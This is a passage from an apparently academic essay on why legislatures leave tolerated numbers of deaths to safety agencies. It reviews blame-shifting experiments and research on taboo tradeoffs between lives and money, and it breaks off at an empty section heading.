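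Taxation and airline safety illustrate the difference. Congress writes tax law in great detail, despite its complexity, because members want to control the special breaks they can offer particular industries. Airline safety also needs technical knowledge, but it offers legislators almost no benefit. They get little credit when planes land safely and face intense scrutiny after a crash. The airline example is meant to support the theory of expertise and costs, but it partly relies on Fiorina's comparison of little credit with a great deal of blame.

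Postell (2023) calls the usual pairing of expertise and blame "only a partial picture" of why Congress delegates. Workload is another reason. American agencies completed more than 2,800 rules in 2013, while Congress passed 72 public laws, according to *Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, 2015). The paper also discusses commitment as a reason to delegate. A legislature may give control of interest rates to an independent central bank because it doubts that legislators would keep inflation low themselves, or may put a policy in an agency's hands to protect it from the next majority. Legislators could leave a safety limit to an agency for the same reason, fearing that their successors would relax it before an election.

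Even when a statute contains exact numbers, legislators may not have chosen them. The Smoot-Hawley Tariff of 1930 was full of exact figures, but Congress largely let the affected industries work them out to their own advantage. A legislature that put tolerated risks into law could likewise end up with figures from the companies that create the risks.

Still, Congress has written detailed technical rules when it wanted to. After boiler explosions killed many steamboat passengers, it passed an act in 1852 that required most large passenger steamers to carry three pumps with chambers at least four inches in diameter and hoses at least two-thirds as long as the vessel. But Congress delegated the rules for ships passing each other, because members could not understand how the proposed wording would work when the tide reversed a river's flow. Schoenbrod uses the act to show that legislators once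 made the difficult choices themselves. The act also supports the theory of expertise, since they delegated the part they found hardest to follow.

### Why voters might accept delegation

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law and the best-known defender of broad delegation, doubts that voters have much reason to elect legislators who refuse to delegate, as they could if delegation cheats them. In a passage that Schoenbrod quotes at length, he argues that people choose a legislator by predicting what she will do next. Knowing whether she generally favours workers or businesses helps them predict that. The exact wording of a bill she voted on helps much less, because she controlled little of it and voted on the bill as a whole.

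Mashaw also thinks delegation can make government more responsive. Voters who want stricter or looser regulation can elect a president who will change how agencies use their existing powers. If Congress had fixed every limit by statute, the new president would have to persuade both chambers to amend each one. A tolerated risk of one in 10,000 might stay in the law for decades after the public came to consider it too high.

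Schoenbrod replies that vague statutes conceal the outlook that Mashaw wants voters to judge. A legislator can promise both to protect health and to avoid economic disruption without saying which matters more when they conflict. Mashaw answers that detailed statutes can hide things too. The Clean Air Act runs to hundreds of pages, and he suspects that the provisions that would most surprise citizens are in its technical sections.

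The appeal to presidential elections has its own weaknesses. Voters choose a president for many policies at once, so someone who dislikes the limit for benzene may still vote for the president who set it. Many citizens cannot tell a statute from a regulation. The president also does not fully control the agencies. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz cite a survey that asked officials who had more influence over their agency's policy, on a scale from minus 4 for congressional committees to plus 4 for the White House. The average answer was between 0 and 1, which suggests that the two share control.

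Williams (2000), in *Congressional Abdication, Legal Theory, and Deliberative Democracy*, objects that the blame-shifting charge against Congress "proves too much". If a vague statute fools voters so easily, there is little reason to expect them to judge a detailed one well. This is a fair point about long technical bills, but it applies less to a tolerated number of deaths, which is easy to communicate to voters.

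Even well-informed voters may have good reason not to punish delegation. Justin Fox and Stuart Jordan showed this in a 2011 formal model, which de Figueiredo and Stiglitz summarise. Voters see that a legislator has delegated, but don't know whether she did it to use an agency's expertise or for a worse reason. This uncertainty can protect her. In an invented example, 60 of 100 legislators delegate only when they need expert help, and the other 40 also do it to dodge blame. Challengers come in the same proportions.

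On a highly technical subject, all 100 representatives delegate, so a voter who sees his own representative do so learns nothing about her motives. The chance that she is dodging blame is still 40 per cent, the same as for any challenger, so he has no reason to replace her.

Suppose that on a simpler subject only 12 of the 60 conscientious legislators delegate, along with 36 of the 40 who dodge blame. Blame-dodgers then make up 75 per cent of the 48 who delegate. A voter whose legislator delegates would do better with a challenger, so delegating would now put the legislator's seat at risk.

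A legislator who wants to avoid blame has more reason to delegate on subjects where she could plausibly need an expert, such as reactor safety or toxic chemicals. A finding that Congress delegates more on complex subjects would therefore fit both the theory that legislators delegate to gain expertise and the theory that they delegate to avoid blame.

### Telling blame-shifting from expertise

Setting a limit for benzene involves choosing how much risk to tolerate and then finding the exposure that produces it. The two explanations differ over the first step, which needs no science. Legislators who delegate because they lack expertise could still vote on the tolerated risk and leave the exposure limit to toxicologists. Legislators who want to avoid blame would omit the tolerated risk, even from laws where they were willing to specify emission cuts or the size of a pump.

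American safety laws mostly fit the second description. That doesn't prove that legislators fear blame, because members who cannot agree on a number would also leave it out. The best test would change only whether voters can see how members vote. In Congress, one-fifth of the members present can demand a recorded vote. If members accepted a tolerated risk in an unrecorded vote, and the same members rejected it in a recorded one, neither a lack of expertise nor honest disagreement would explain the change.

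Researchers have mostly had to make rougher comparisons. Lavertu's *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (2013) reanalysed 247 of the laws collected by Epstein and O'Halloran. He used opinion polls to separate subjects that the public often named as the country's most important problem from those it rarely named. On the rarely named subjects, 36 per cent of provisions delegated authority, compared with 25 per cent on the others.

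This fits poorly with a simple theory of blame avoidance, since legislators should fear blame most when the public is watching. But attention also increases the credit legislators can claim, so Fiorina's comparison could favour either delegation or a detailed statute. Lavertu suspects that organised interests want detailed statutes on prominent subjects because later public attention could upset an agency's decisions. He also found no clear link between delegation and how close the House vote was, although members should most want to avoid taking a position in bitter disputes.

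If legislators delegate to find a scapegoat, they should be most willing to do so when the president is from the other party, because any failure by the agencies will embarrass their opponents. If they care about the policy, they should be least willing to delegate then. Most studies find that Congress gives agencies less discretion when their preferences differ from its own, which favours the policy explanation. The result is not entirely robust, and it disappeared in Lavertu's analysis once he accounted for public attention.

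All these figures give every provision the same weight, which is a weakness when a law deals with deadly risks. Suppose Congress passes a chemical plant law with fifty provisions. Forty-nine specify valves, inspections and fees, and one tells an agency to ensure "adequate" safety. The law scores only 2 per cent for delegation, even though Congress has left the agency to decide how many deaths to accept.

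## Experiments on whether delegation reduces blame

Fiorina's comparison of credit and blame depends on how much blame a legislator avoids by delegating, which experimenters have since tried to measure. In the best-known laboratory game, people escaped most of the punishment for an unfair decision by letting someone else make it. Experiments on public services have found much smaller effects.

### A game with an unfair choice

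In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs. One player, the decider, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair split, which gave 9 points each to herself and a second player, the delegate, and 1 point each to two receivers. She could also pass the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. The delegate had no special knowledge and the same financial interest as the decider, so the usual reasons for delegating did not apply.

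A computer then picked one receiver, who could spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players. Fair splits led to almost no punishment. The table shows the average points that receivers took after an unfair split. The last row comes from a separate version of the game, in which the decider could leave the choice to a computerised die.

| How the unfair split came about | Taken from the decider | Taken from the delegate |
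|---|---|---|
| The decider chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The decider delegated and the delegate chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The decider left it to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Passing the choice to the delegate cut the decider's punishment for an unfair split by about 70 per cent. Many deciders seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent delegated when receivers could punish and 17 per cent did when receivers could not. Each figure comes from only about 35 deciders, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

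Delegating also earned deciders the most, an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Another group of students played the game ten times, and the receivers still punished mainly the delegate. Deciders delegated in 53 per cent of the first five rounds and 66 per cent of the last five.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by how much each player raised the probability of the unfair split. In the main version, 17 per cent of deciders chose the unfair split themselves, 56 per cent delegated, and 40 per cent of the delegates who then had to choose were unfair. Someone who knew these figures would have put the chance of an unfair split, before anyone moved, at:

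0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.394

Delegating raises the chance of an unfair split only from 39.4 to 40 per cent, and the delegate's unfair choice raises it from 40 to 100. The decider therefore accounts for about 1 per cent of the increase. This measure of responsibility predicted punishment better than measures based on the players' intentions or on how unequal the outcome was. Receivers still gave deciders a quarter of the punishment, which is more than the measure predicts. Bartling and Fischbacher point out that a decider who delegates could have guaranteed a fair split.

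Applied to safety law, the measure assigns a legislator more responsibility for deaths if she delegates a limit to an agency she knows is lax than if she delegates it to one as strict as she is.

The version with the die is the closest to a vote on a numeric risk tolerance, because the decider knowingly accepted a 40 per cent chance of harming others. Receivers took 2.98 points from her if the die produced the unfair split and 0.56 if it produced the fair one, although she had made the same decision in both cases. Deciders in that version who chose the unfair split directly lost 4.64 points. When the die produced the unfair split, having accepted a stated risk rather than chosen that split thus reduced the punishment by about a third, much less than handing the choice to a person could. If voters react in the same way, a legislator will be blamed less for letting an agency choose the risk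 than for voting for the same risk herself. The comparison is loose, because the decider could have eliminated the risk by giving up 4 points, whereas few safety laws can eliminate a risk.

### Agents with little or no power

The delegate in the Zurich game could choose a fair split. In Oexl and Grossman (2013), *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, the intermediary could choose only between two unfair ones. Receivers still punished deciders less for delegating than for choosing an unfair split directly. They also punished the intermediary more than when the decider chose, even though the intermediary had no fair option. This extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw, so it may depend on the intermediary appearing to make a choice.

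In an experiment by Coffman (2011), which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, observers could punish only the decider, yet they punished her less when she kept the money through an intermediary. This suggests that having someone else to punish is not the only reason deciders who delegate are punished less.

Hill had a different objection to these games, which was that players may not think an unequal split is wrong, and taking someone's points may not express blame. In his own experiments, he gave participants short scenarios in which a legislature delegated a decision to an agency, and asked them to rate how blameworthy the legislature and the agency were. Participants blamed the legislature significantly less when it delegated than when it brought about the outcome itself, even if the agency had no power to change anything.

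Hill's scenarios resemble lawmaking more closely than experiments in which people divide money. But his participants learned who had done what from a short text, and no opposition party told them that the agency had been powerless.

Delegation can also change what people do. In three laboratory experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), players either shared money with a recipient themselves or hired an agent to decide how much to share. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and often close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher interpret this to mean that the player who hires the agent feels less responsible, and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders.

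If delegation has a similar effect in government, leaving a number out of a statute could increase deaths as well as hide who accepted them. But the agents in these experiments worked for people who wanted to keep the money, whereas a safety agency has a legal duty to protect the people at risk. Its staff may well choose a stricter limit than legislators would.

### Blame for damaged streets

*Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure* (James, Jilke and colleagues, 2016) tested whether delegating an ordinary public service reduces blame. The researchers asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in "Normaltown", where elected local politicians used taxes to fund street maintenance. Participants looked at three photographs of badly damaged streets, read one of four versions of a notice from the local government's website, and then rated how much the politicians were to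 blame, from 0 to 100.

| Who managed the repairs, according to the notice | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| No information | 75.4 |
| The politicians themselves | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the local government | 76.4 |
| A private company under contract | 77.9 |

People who read that an in-house unit managed the repairs blamed the politicians about 4 points less than people who read that the politicians managed the repairs themselves, but no less than people who had read nothing about the arrangements. Politicians therefore benefited from announcing that they had delegated only if voters would otherwise have thought that politicians ran the service.

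The contract with a private company made no statistically significant difference to blame. James and colleagues suggest that people held the choice of a private company against the politicians. They cite a poll in which 40 per cent of citizens were concerned about private companies' involvement in public services, compared with 27 per cent for charities and voluntary organisations. The result may not need this explanation, since the difference between the company and the in-house unit was less than 2 points and also not significant.

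*A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with a larger sample of 3,600 people in the original Western setting, Hong Kong and South Korea. Unlike the original, it found that contracting out to a private company reduced blame, though the effects of delegation were typically weaker in the two East Asian samples. Only 250 people read each notice in the original experiment, so it may have been too small to detect the effect.

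Other survey experiments also leave the size of the effect in doubt. Marvel and Girth (2015) found mixed support for the idea that using a contractor, or adding more links between politicians and the provider, makes politicians seem less in control and so less to blame. Piatak, Mohr and Leland compared local governments with private contractors and found that people blame whoever provides the service directly.

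In Normaltown, delegating to the in-house unit lowered blame by about 5 per cent compared with hands-on management, while delegation in the Zurich game lowered it by 70 per cent. The two scales measure different things, but the gap is large enough to matter. The Zurich receivers saw the decider give up all control over the split. Everyone in the Normaltown experiment knew that the politicians still paid for the repairs, and no version of the notice brought their blame below 75. A small reduction could still help a politician because people usually have to be very dissatisfied before they complain or cast a protest vote, as James and colleagues note.

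### Blame in European newspapers

Participants in an experiment read only what the researcher gives them, while real voters hear about a failure from journalists and rival politicians. In *Blame Shifting and Blame Obfuscation*, Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues therefore counted public statements of blame in seven newspapers from Germany, France, Austria and Britain. They compared periods before and after the European Union (EU) changed who carried out two contested policies.

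The first policy was the rescue of indebted eurozone countries. From May 2010, the EU relied mainly on emergency funds that member governments controlled. Over the next year, 62 per cent of the statements blamed those governments. In 2012 the European Central Bank, which is independent of them, took on a larger role by offering to buy the debt of struggling countries. Over the year that followed, the governments' share fell to 34 per cent, and the bank's rose from 8 to 43 per cent. The total number of statements did not change significantly. Even some opposition politicians blamed the bank instead of the government.

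The second policy was controlling migration across the Mediterranean. The EU first relied on its own border agency, Frontex, and later supported the Libyan coast guard instead. The governments' share of the blame stayed roughly the same, but the number of statements fell from 164 to 59. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues conclude that an independent agent draws blame away from governments, while an agent outside the government apparatus reduces the total amount of blame.

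These two cases are suggestive but cannot isolate the effect of delegation. Both crises had eased by the second period, which might explain why newspapers printed less blame over migration, but would less easily explain why blame for the bailouts moved to the bank. The bank also announced its own programme, with the governments' tacit consent, which is quite different from a legislature telling an agency by law what to decide.

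### How well the results apply to deaths

An unfair split cost each receiver 4 points, or less than $10. Deaths are likely to make people much angrier, but they could blame the agency, the legislature or both. Experiments on small losses therefore cannot settle how people would divide the blame for a fatal accident.

A study of Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than a thousand people in 2005, suggests that party loyalty would affect whether delegation reduces blame. According to James and colleagues, Malhotra and Kuo (2008) found that people who learned officials' party affiliations tended to blame those from the opposing party. A legislator who delegates to an agency run by her own party may therefore get less protection than the Zurich game implies, at least among voters who dislike that party.

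The Zurich receivers also knew the rules and saw who had made the choice. Someone whose husband dies of leukaemia may know which factory he worked in but not that a legislature decided, forty years earlier, to leave the limit on benzene to an agency. The closest parallel is the Normaltown group that read nothing about who managed the repairs. That group blamed the politicians about as much as the group that read about an in-house unit did, so ignorance of the delegation did not reduce the blame. It might do more to reduce blame for a national legislator, because participants at least knew that the Normaltown politicians paid for the streets.

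Many of the legislators who passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970 had left Congress by 1987, when OSHA secured its lower limit for benzene. If delegation deflected any blame for later deaths, it mostly helped their successors. A legislator thinking about the next election has a more immediate reason to leave out the number of acceptable deaths, because an opponent could quote her vote for it within months. The Zurich game and the street experiment measure blame after a bad outcome, so they provide little evidence about this danger. Experiments on people's anger at trading lives for money are more relevant.

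### When blame returns to the delegator

Politicians keep more of the blame when they are visibly still in control. In Normaltown, participants blamed politicians most when the notice named them as managers of the repairs. In the euro crisis, newspaper coverage contained more blame of governments while they controlled the rescue funds than after the central bank stepped in.

Hill's result seems to contradict this, since his participants blamed the legislature less even when the agency was powerless. Both findings can be true if a powerless agent gives some protection from blame and an independent one gives more. In public life, opponents and journalists also have a reason to point out who is really in charge.

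Legislators would therefore lose much of the protection from blame that delegation offers if they had to approve every safety limit before it took effect. The Congressional Review Act preserves more of that protection, because an agency's rule stands unless Congress votes to repeal it. A member who never votes on the rule has less to explain, even though Congress could have stopped it.

Blame can also reach politicians late. Wegrich and Bach studied a crisis in Berlin's public transport, where several bodies shared responsibility. According to a summary by Berlin's Hertie School, politicians became the focus of public blame only gradually, and their attempts to shift it worked less well over time. When a failure stays in the news for years, reporters have time to trace responsibility from the contractor to the agency and then to the people who set up the agency. After a single accident, attention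 may fade before they get that far.

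## Why people punish those who weigh lives against money

People can punish a legislator who votes for an acceptable number of deaths even before anyone dies, because many of them object to weighing lives against money at all. If a pollster asks how much money would justify one extra death, some of them will refuse to name a sum and think worse of the pollster for asking.

Psychologists call a value sacred if a community holds that it must not be traded for ordinary goods such as money. A taboo tradeoff is between a sacred value, such as a life, and a secular one, such as money. A tragic tradeoff is between two sacred values, such as one person's life and another's. These labels describe what people profess, and Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, accept that people's choices may contradict what their community proclaims. For example, someone who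 calls life priceless may still buy the cheaper car with fewer airbags.

### Four kinds of relationship

In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) trace the offence to the different relationships people have with each other. They argue that people organise social life with four models, each of which permits a different kind of comparison, and the same thing, such as a meal, can fall under any of the four.

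| Model | Comparison it permits | What a guest owes for a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Communal Sharing | Who belongs to the group | A hug, after a mother's Thanksgiving dinner |
| Authority Ranking | Who ranks higher | Loyalty or respect, after a state dinner with the president |
| Equality Matching | Who owes whom a turn | A dinner in return, after a meal at a colleague's house |
| Market Pricing | Ratios, such as prices and wages | The bill, after a meal at a restaurant |

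People take offence when someone applies the rules of one kind of relationship to another. A son who asks for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner insults his mother, and a restaurant will object if a customer offers a hug instead of paying.

Market Pricing uses ratios, such as $10 million per expected death, whereas people in a Communal Sharing relationship give care when someone needs it and don't keep accounts. Fiske and Tetlock think Americans place human bodies and basic needs under Communal Sharing. Anyone who works out the price of a life therefore seems to have left the relationship, much like a father who knows what sum he would take for his daughter. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, meaning that comparing two things damages one of them.

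People can find a comparison hard without finding it offensive. Shoppers, for example, may compare apples with oranges badly, but they feel no shame about it. In *What's bad is easy*, Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin used 22 scenarios to explore why people disapprove of some choices, and tried to separate taboo choices from difficult or confusing ones. The difference matters to a legislature because clearer figures might help voters with a hard comparison, but Fiske and Tetlock expect even thoughtful, well-informed people to find some tradeoffs outrageous.

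Fiske and Tetlock also predict how much anger a tradeoff will cause. They rank the models from Communal Sharing at the top, through Authority Ranking and Equality Matching, to Market Pricing at the bottom. Moving something down this ranking should offend people more than moving it up, and the longest drop should offend them most. For example, people buy birthday presents to give away but think it crass to sell one they received. Most Americans would think it wrong to swap an eye for a kidney, and worse to buy the kidney. Fiske and Tetlock present the ranking as a general tendency, with exceptions in some cultures.

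The boundaries also change over time and between settings. During the American Civil War a wealthy man could pay someone else to serve in his place, which now seems wrong. In Burkina Faso, Moose villagers would happily thresh a neighbour's grain for free but took an offer of wages as an insult, though they worked for wages elsewhere. A society could therefore come to treat a price per life as ordinary, as economists who advise safety agencies already do.

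The theory implies that a value of a statistical life should cause more anger than Britain's nuclear risk limit, though Fiske and Tetlock did not test this. The limit is the same for every member of the public, which resembles Equality Matching, while a value of a statistical life belongs to Market Pricing. But this difference gives a legislator who votes for a limit little protection, because an opponent need only ask what the public got in return for the deaths. The answer is usually cheaper electricity or something else with a price.

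### The hospital director

Tetlock and colleagues first tested whether people get angry when sacred things have a price. In the early 1990s they recruited 127 students from campus political groups, from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged ordinary purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and sales that American law forbade, such as selling votes, body parts and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale of outrage, the forbidden sales averaged 4.48 and the ordinary purchases 2.68. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the forbidden sales, but libertarians hardly minded them, though only 12 took part.

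The anger extended to people who failed to object. Students were asked about an elected student politician who would not oppose funding for a group whose invited speaker wanted to legalise the sale of adoption rights. The more outraged students were somewhat more likely to think badly of this politician. A legislator could also be blamed for not objecting when a colleague proposes an acceptable number of deaths.

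Tetlock and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to a public decision about safety. The 228 participants read about Robert, who manages health care at a major hospital. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old who would otherwise die, or on better equipment and salaries to attract doctors. In the tragic version, he had one liver for two dying boys. The researchers also varied which option Robert chose, and whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and took a long time.

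Robert caused the most outrage, an average of 5.71 out of 7, when he thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital. He caused the least, an average of 1.51, when he quickly chose to save Johnny. The table gives the averages across both outcomes.

| Robert's choice | Easy and quick | Difficult and slow |
|---|---|---|
| A child or $1 million (taboo) | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child or another (tragic) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

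When Robert weighed a child's life against money, participants were angrier at him if he thought about it for a long time. Even if he saved Johnny in the end, hesitating made him look worse. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that participants distrusted anyone who needed so long to consider the dollar value of a child's life. When Robert had to choose between two boys, long thought made participants less angry. They took the delay as a sign of respect, and it made almost no difference which boy he saved (3.72 for Johnny, 3.81 for the other).

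This is awkward for a legislature, which does much of its deliberating in public. A bill that stated a tolerated number of deaths would go through hearings, amendments and debates, where voters could watch members weigh lives against costs. A clause that requires "adequate protection" can pass without that discussion.

The story differs from a safety law in ways that probably increased the outrage. Johnny has a name and an age, while a safety standard protects statistical lives. The story also did not mention other patients whom better equipment might have saved. If it had, participants might have seen a tragic tradeoff. The experiment also made the difficult decision a slow one, so the anger may have come from Robert's inner conflict more than from the time he took.

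Participants were also less willing to punish Robert than to condemn him. The researchers asked whether he should lose his job, whether he should escape punishment and whether a friend should end the friendship over the decision. Participants' answers, combined on a seven-point scale, averaged only 3.01 for the taboo versions and 2.67 for the tragic ones. But even mild disapproval can be enough for a voter to punish a legislator, since that only requires choosing someone else.

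Reading about a taboo tradeoff also made people want to do something virtuous, a response Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing. Participants who read about the $1 million were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who read about the two boys (4.88 versus 4.06). In the earlier experiment, liberal and conservative students were more willing, by about a point, to campaign against auctions of adoption rights if they had just considered the forbidden sales. Politicians may react similarly. After a debate about what a life is worth, a member could show her loyalties by proposing a new rescue service, whether or not it was the best use of the money.

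Using even an accurate risk figure can become taboo because of the people it affects. In another experiment, participants set the price of fire insurance for a house in a neighbourhood where 1 in 100 houses had a fire each year. Some then learned that most people there were Black, and had a chance to change the price. Participants with liberal views on race cut it by an average of $190, and the others by $22. In a companion experiment, liberals were no more likely than others to dispute such statistics, but more likely to think it wrong to use them. People could object to a tolerated risk for the same reason if a poor or minority neighbourhood bore most of it, even if the engineers had calculated it correctly.

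### Jurors and companies that priced safety

Juries can make a company pay damages for having weighed lives against costs. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist known for his work on the value of a statistical life, studied this in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). He gave about 500 jury-eligible adults invented cases in which a carmaker had decided against a safety improvement and people had died. In some versions, the company had first compared the improvement's cost with the value of the lives it would save.

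The mock jurors tended to punish a company more severely if it had weighed lives against money than if it had not. They were also harsher if the company had used a higher value of life. This is perverse, because a company that puts a higher value on life will install more safety equipment. One likely explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. A company that values a life at several million dollars gives jurors a larger figure to start from when they set the penalty.

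A taboo is not the only possible reason for this result. A company that calculates how many people will die shows that it knew of the danger, while one that never did the calculation may only have been careless. The law often treats knowingly accepting a danger as worse than overlooking it, and jurors may have done the same. Either reaction could also hurt legislators who put a number of acceptable deaths in a statute.

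A carmaker keeps the money it saves by accepting a risk, but a legislature usually passes the savings on to customers or taxpayers, so voters may be more forgiving than jurors. A company can also avoid punishment more easily, because its lawyers can advise the engineers not to write the calculation down. Legislators have to publish their statutes, so the closest they can come is to let someone else set the number.

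### Politicians who explain a difficult choice

A legislator might hope to escape the anger by explaining honestly why the choice is hard. In *Coping With Trade-Offs*, Tetlock (2000) examined how people respond to such explanations. Students who were pro-choice, pro-life or ambivalent about abortion judged politicians who argued for one side or the other, according to a summary in *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan.

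Some of the politicians denied that the issue involved any tradeoff. Others admitted the tradeoff and said the right answer was uncertain. In the most complex explanations, politicians recognised that people on both sides had legitimate feelings, then gave philosophical reasons for leaning one way.

The more complex the explanation, the less the politician's own side trusted and respected her. Tetlock called this the "traitor" effect. Her opponents gave her little credit for taking their view seriously, and may have liked her slightly less. She did better only among people who were deeply ambivalent.

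Whether a legislator gains votes by being candid therefore depends on how many voters are ambivalent. Suppose that 50 of 100 voters agree with her, 30 disagree and 20 are ambivalent. If an honest explanation drives away one in ten of those who agree with her, she loses 5 votes and needs to win over a quarter of the ambivalent voters to break even. If only 10 voters were ambivalent, she would need half of them.

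Caplan reports the direction of these effects but not their size, and the participants were students judging politicians in an experiment. Abortion is also unusual because so many people already belong to a side. Few voters have a settled opinion on how often a dam may fail, so more of them might be open to a careful explanation, at least until the parties take opposing positions.

Fiske and Tetlock cite evidence that responsibility affects how politicians talk about such choices. Researchers who analysed statements by American senators and by British and Italian parliamentarians found few explicit attempts to weigh competing values. Politicians who had to allocate scarce resources made such attempts more often than those whose main job was to oppose. A minister has to explain why money went to one hospital and not another, while her critics can demand the best treatment for every patient.

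### Delay, obscurity and passing the buck

Decision-makers cannot avoid taboo tradeoffs, because money is limited. Since these tradeoffs anger people, Fiske and Tetlock predict that decision-makers will conceal the choice, describe it vaguely, delay it or pass it to someone else. A little-known committee can decide how much to spend on safer cars or aircraft. If someone asks about the criteria, officials can obscure them by appealing to shared values. Fiske and Tetlock's example is the statement that OSHA "would never put a price tag on life".

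The opposition can counter these tactics by exposing the tradeoff and calling the government callous. But a party that expects to govern soon has a reason to hold back, because it will then face the same choice. Fiske and Tetlock suggest that rival parties may therefore tacitly agree to leave taboo tradeoffs to agencies and courts. This adds an agreement between parties to Fiorina's account of delegation, in which each legislator compares her own credit and blame. If both parties keep quiet, voters have nobody to punish for the silence and may not learn that there was a choice to make.

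A laboratory simulation by Tetlock and Boettger (1994), which Fiske and Tetlock describe, tested part of the prediction. Participants played US Food and Drug Administration officials deciding whether to allow an invented anti-clotting drug, Carozile, on the market. Depending on the version, the drug would save 300, 600 or 900 people, and its side-effects would kill nobody, 100 people or 300 people. Nobody could tell in advance who would live or die. Some participants decided anonymously, and others had to answer for their decision in public.

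Participants were much more interested in delay when they were publicly accountable and had to decide whether to allow a banned drug that would kill some people while saving others. They could put off the decision for up to a year, although the researchers had told them there was virtually no chance of finding a drug without side-effects in that time. They were also eager to refer the decision to an invented Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis when they could.

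In some versions, delay meant many more deaths. A drug that saves 900 people and kills 100 leaves 800 more people alive. Fiske and Tetlock explain politicians' reluctance partly by negativity bias, and cite an estimate that losses count about twice as much as gains. Doubling the 100 deaths gives 200, far fewer than the 900 lives saved, so this ratio alone cannot explain the delay. Participants may have thought that the public would blame them for the people the drug killed but not for those who died without it.

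The Carozile decision was by definition a tragic tradeoff, because it set lives against lives. In the hospital experiment, observers thought well of a director who agonised over choosing between two children. Participants who played officials still tried to avoid such a choice, perhaps because they expected more anger than they would have faced. Removing money from the comparison may therefore make the public more tolerant without making legislators more willing to vote.

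The surge in delay also came when approval would change the status quo. A legislature that already has a law requiring "adequate protection" is in a similar position. People die under that law, but the current members inherited it. If they replaced the phrase with a tolerated number of deaths, those deaths would seem to result from their own decision, even if the new limit were stricter.

### Making the tradeoff acceptable

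People drop their objections more easily than their first reaction suggests. In *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), Tetlock reports that they often accept a trade-off they had called outrageous once someone describes it as routine or tragic.

According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, 90 per cent of respondents opposed markets for organs and for adoption. Their main objections were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that other solutions might work. Tetlock then asked them to imagine that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income, and that every other method had failed. Opposition fell to 60 per cent, so about a third of the opponents changed their minds, but most respondents still opposed the markets after he had addressed their main objections.

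A legislator could apply the same method to a safety rule. Suppose a filter costs $16 million for each death it prevents, and better ambulances cost $4 million for each death they prevent. The money that prevents one death with the filter would prevent four with ambulances, so she can present the decision as one life against four without mentioning what a life is worth. Her argument holds only if the money goes to ambulances. If a power company keeps it, or customers spend it on holidays, an opponent can fairly reply that she traded lives for money.

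Technical language can make a tradeoff between lives and money look routine. Few people will feel outrage at a limit in millisieverts or a "regulatory focus level". Such language helps an agency adopt a figure, but it helps a legislator less, because opponents have good reason to restate the figure as a number of deaths.

Fiske and Tetlock prefer a more open method, which they call pluralizing. Each member of a group has to devise and defend one plausible solution from each of the four models. For a shortage of organs, these might be an appeal for donations, a legal duty to donate, a rule that only willing donors can receive organs, and a market. The group then looks for a combination that works without offending deeply held intuitions. Britain's nuclear rules resemble such a combination, since they set an equal ceiling on everyone's risk and apply a cost test to risks below it. Fiske and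 Tetlock report no trial of the method, and they recognise that politicians often prefer not to challenge a taboo.

### When protection becomes expensive

Most of this research used low stakes. Participants could insist that Robert spend $1 million on Johnny without giving up anything themselves. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, argue that people must defer less to sacred values as the stakes rise, because they cannot spend without limit on every sacred cause. A pseudo-sacred value is one that people call priceless but will trade away once protecting it requires a large enough sacrifice.

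The one-in-a-million risk that kills 340 people a year in a country of 340 million shows how quickly the cost can grow. If removing the risk cost $16 million per death prevented, each person's share would be:

340 deaths × $16 million ÷ 340 million people = $16 a year

At $1 billion per death prevented, the share would be $1,000 a year. Many people might pay $16 to remove the risk, but far fewer would pay $1,000 every year to remove one of the many small risks they face. Someone who really thought life was priceless would have to agree to pay it. Anyone who refuses has a limit on what she will pay, even if she never says so.

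The outrage in the hospital experiment therefore probably overstates how voters would respond to a safety rule that raised their own bills. But they would not necessarily thank a legislator for stating the limit. Tetlock and colleagues expect implicit prices to lead to political blame games, and they think the attraction of moral absolutes is strong and perhaps essential to social cohesion. A voter can object to a $1,000 bill and, a month later, to a politician's remark about acceptable deaths, so the politician is safest keeping the bill down and not making the remark.

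Their argument concerns the cost of protection. Stakes can also rise because more people might die, and this could push voters the other way. Someone who accepts a one-in-a-million risk from a power station may refuse the same odds of an accident that kills a whole city, whatever it costs to prevent.

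## What happened when officials put a figure on deaths

American agencies priced lives for decades with little public protest, although the experiments suggest that officials who do this should face anger every time. A price alone is therefore not enough to provoke protest. Four disputes between 2003 and 2011 help to show what else is needed. Another dispute began in 2026, when an agency stopped using a price.

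### A lower value for people over 70

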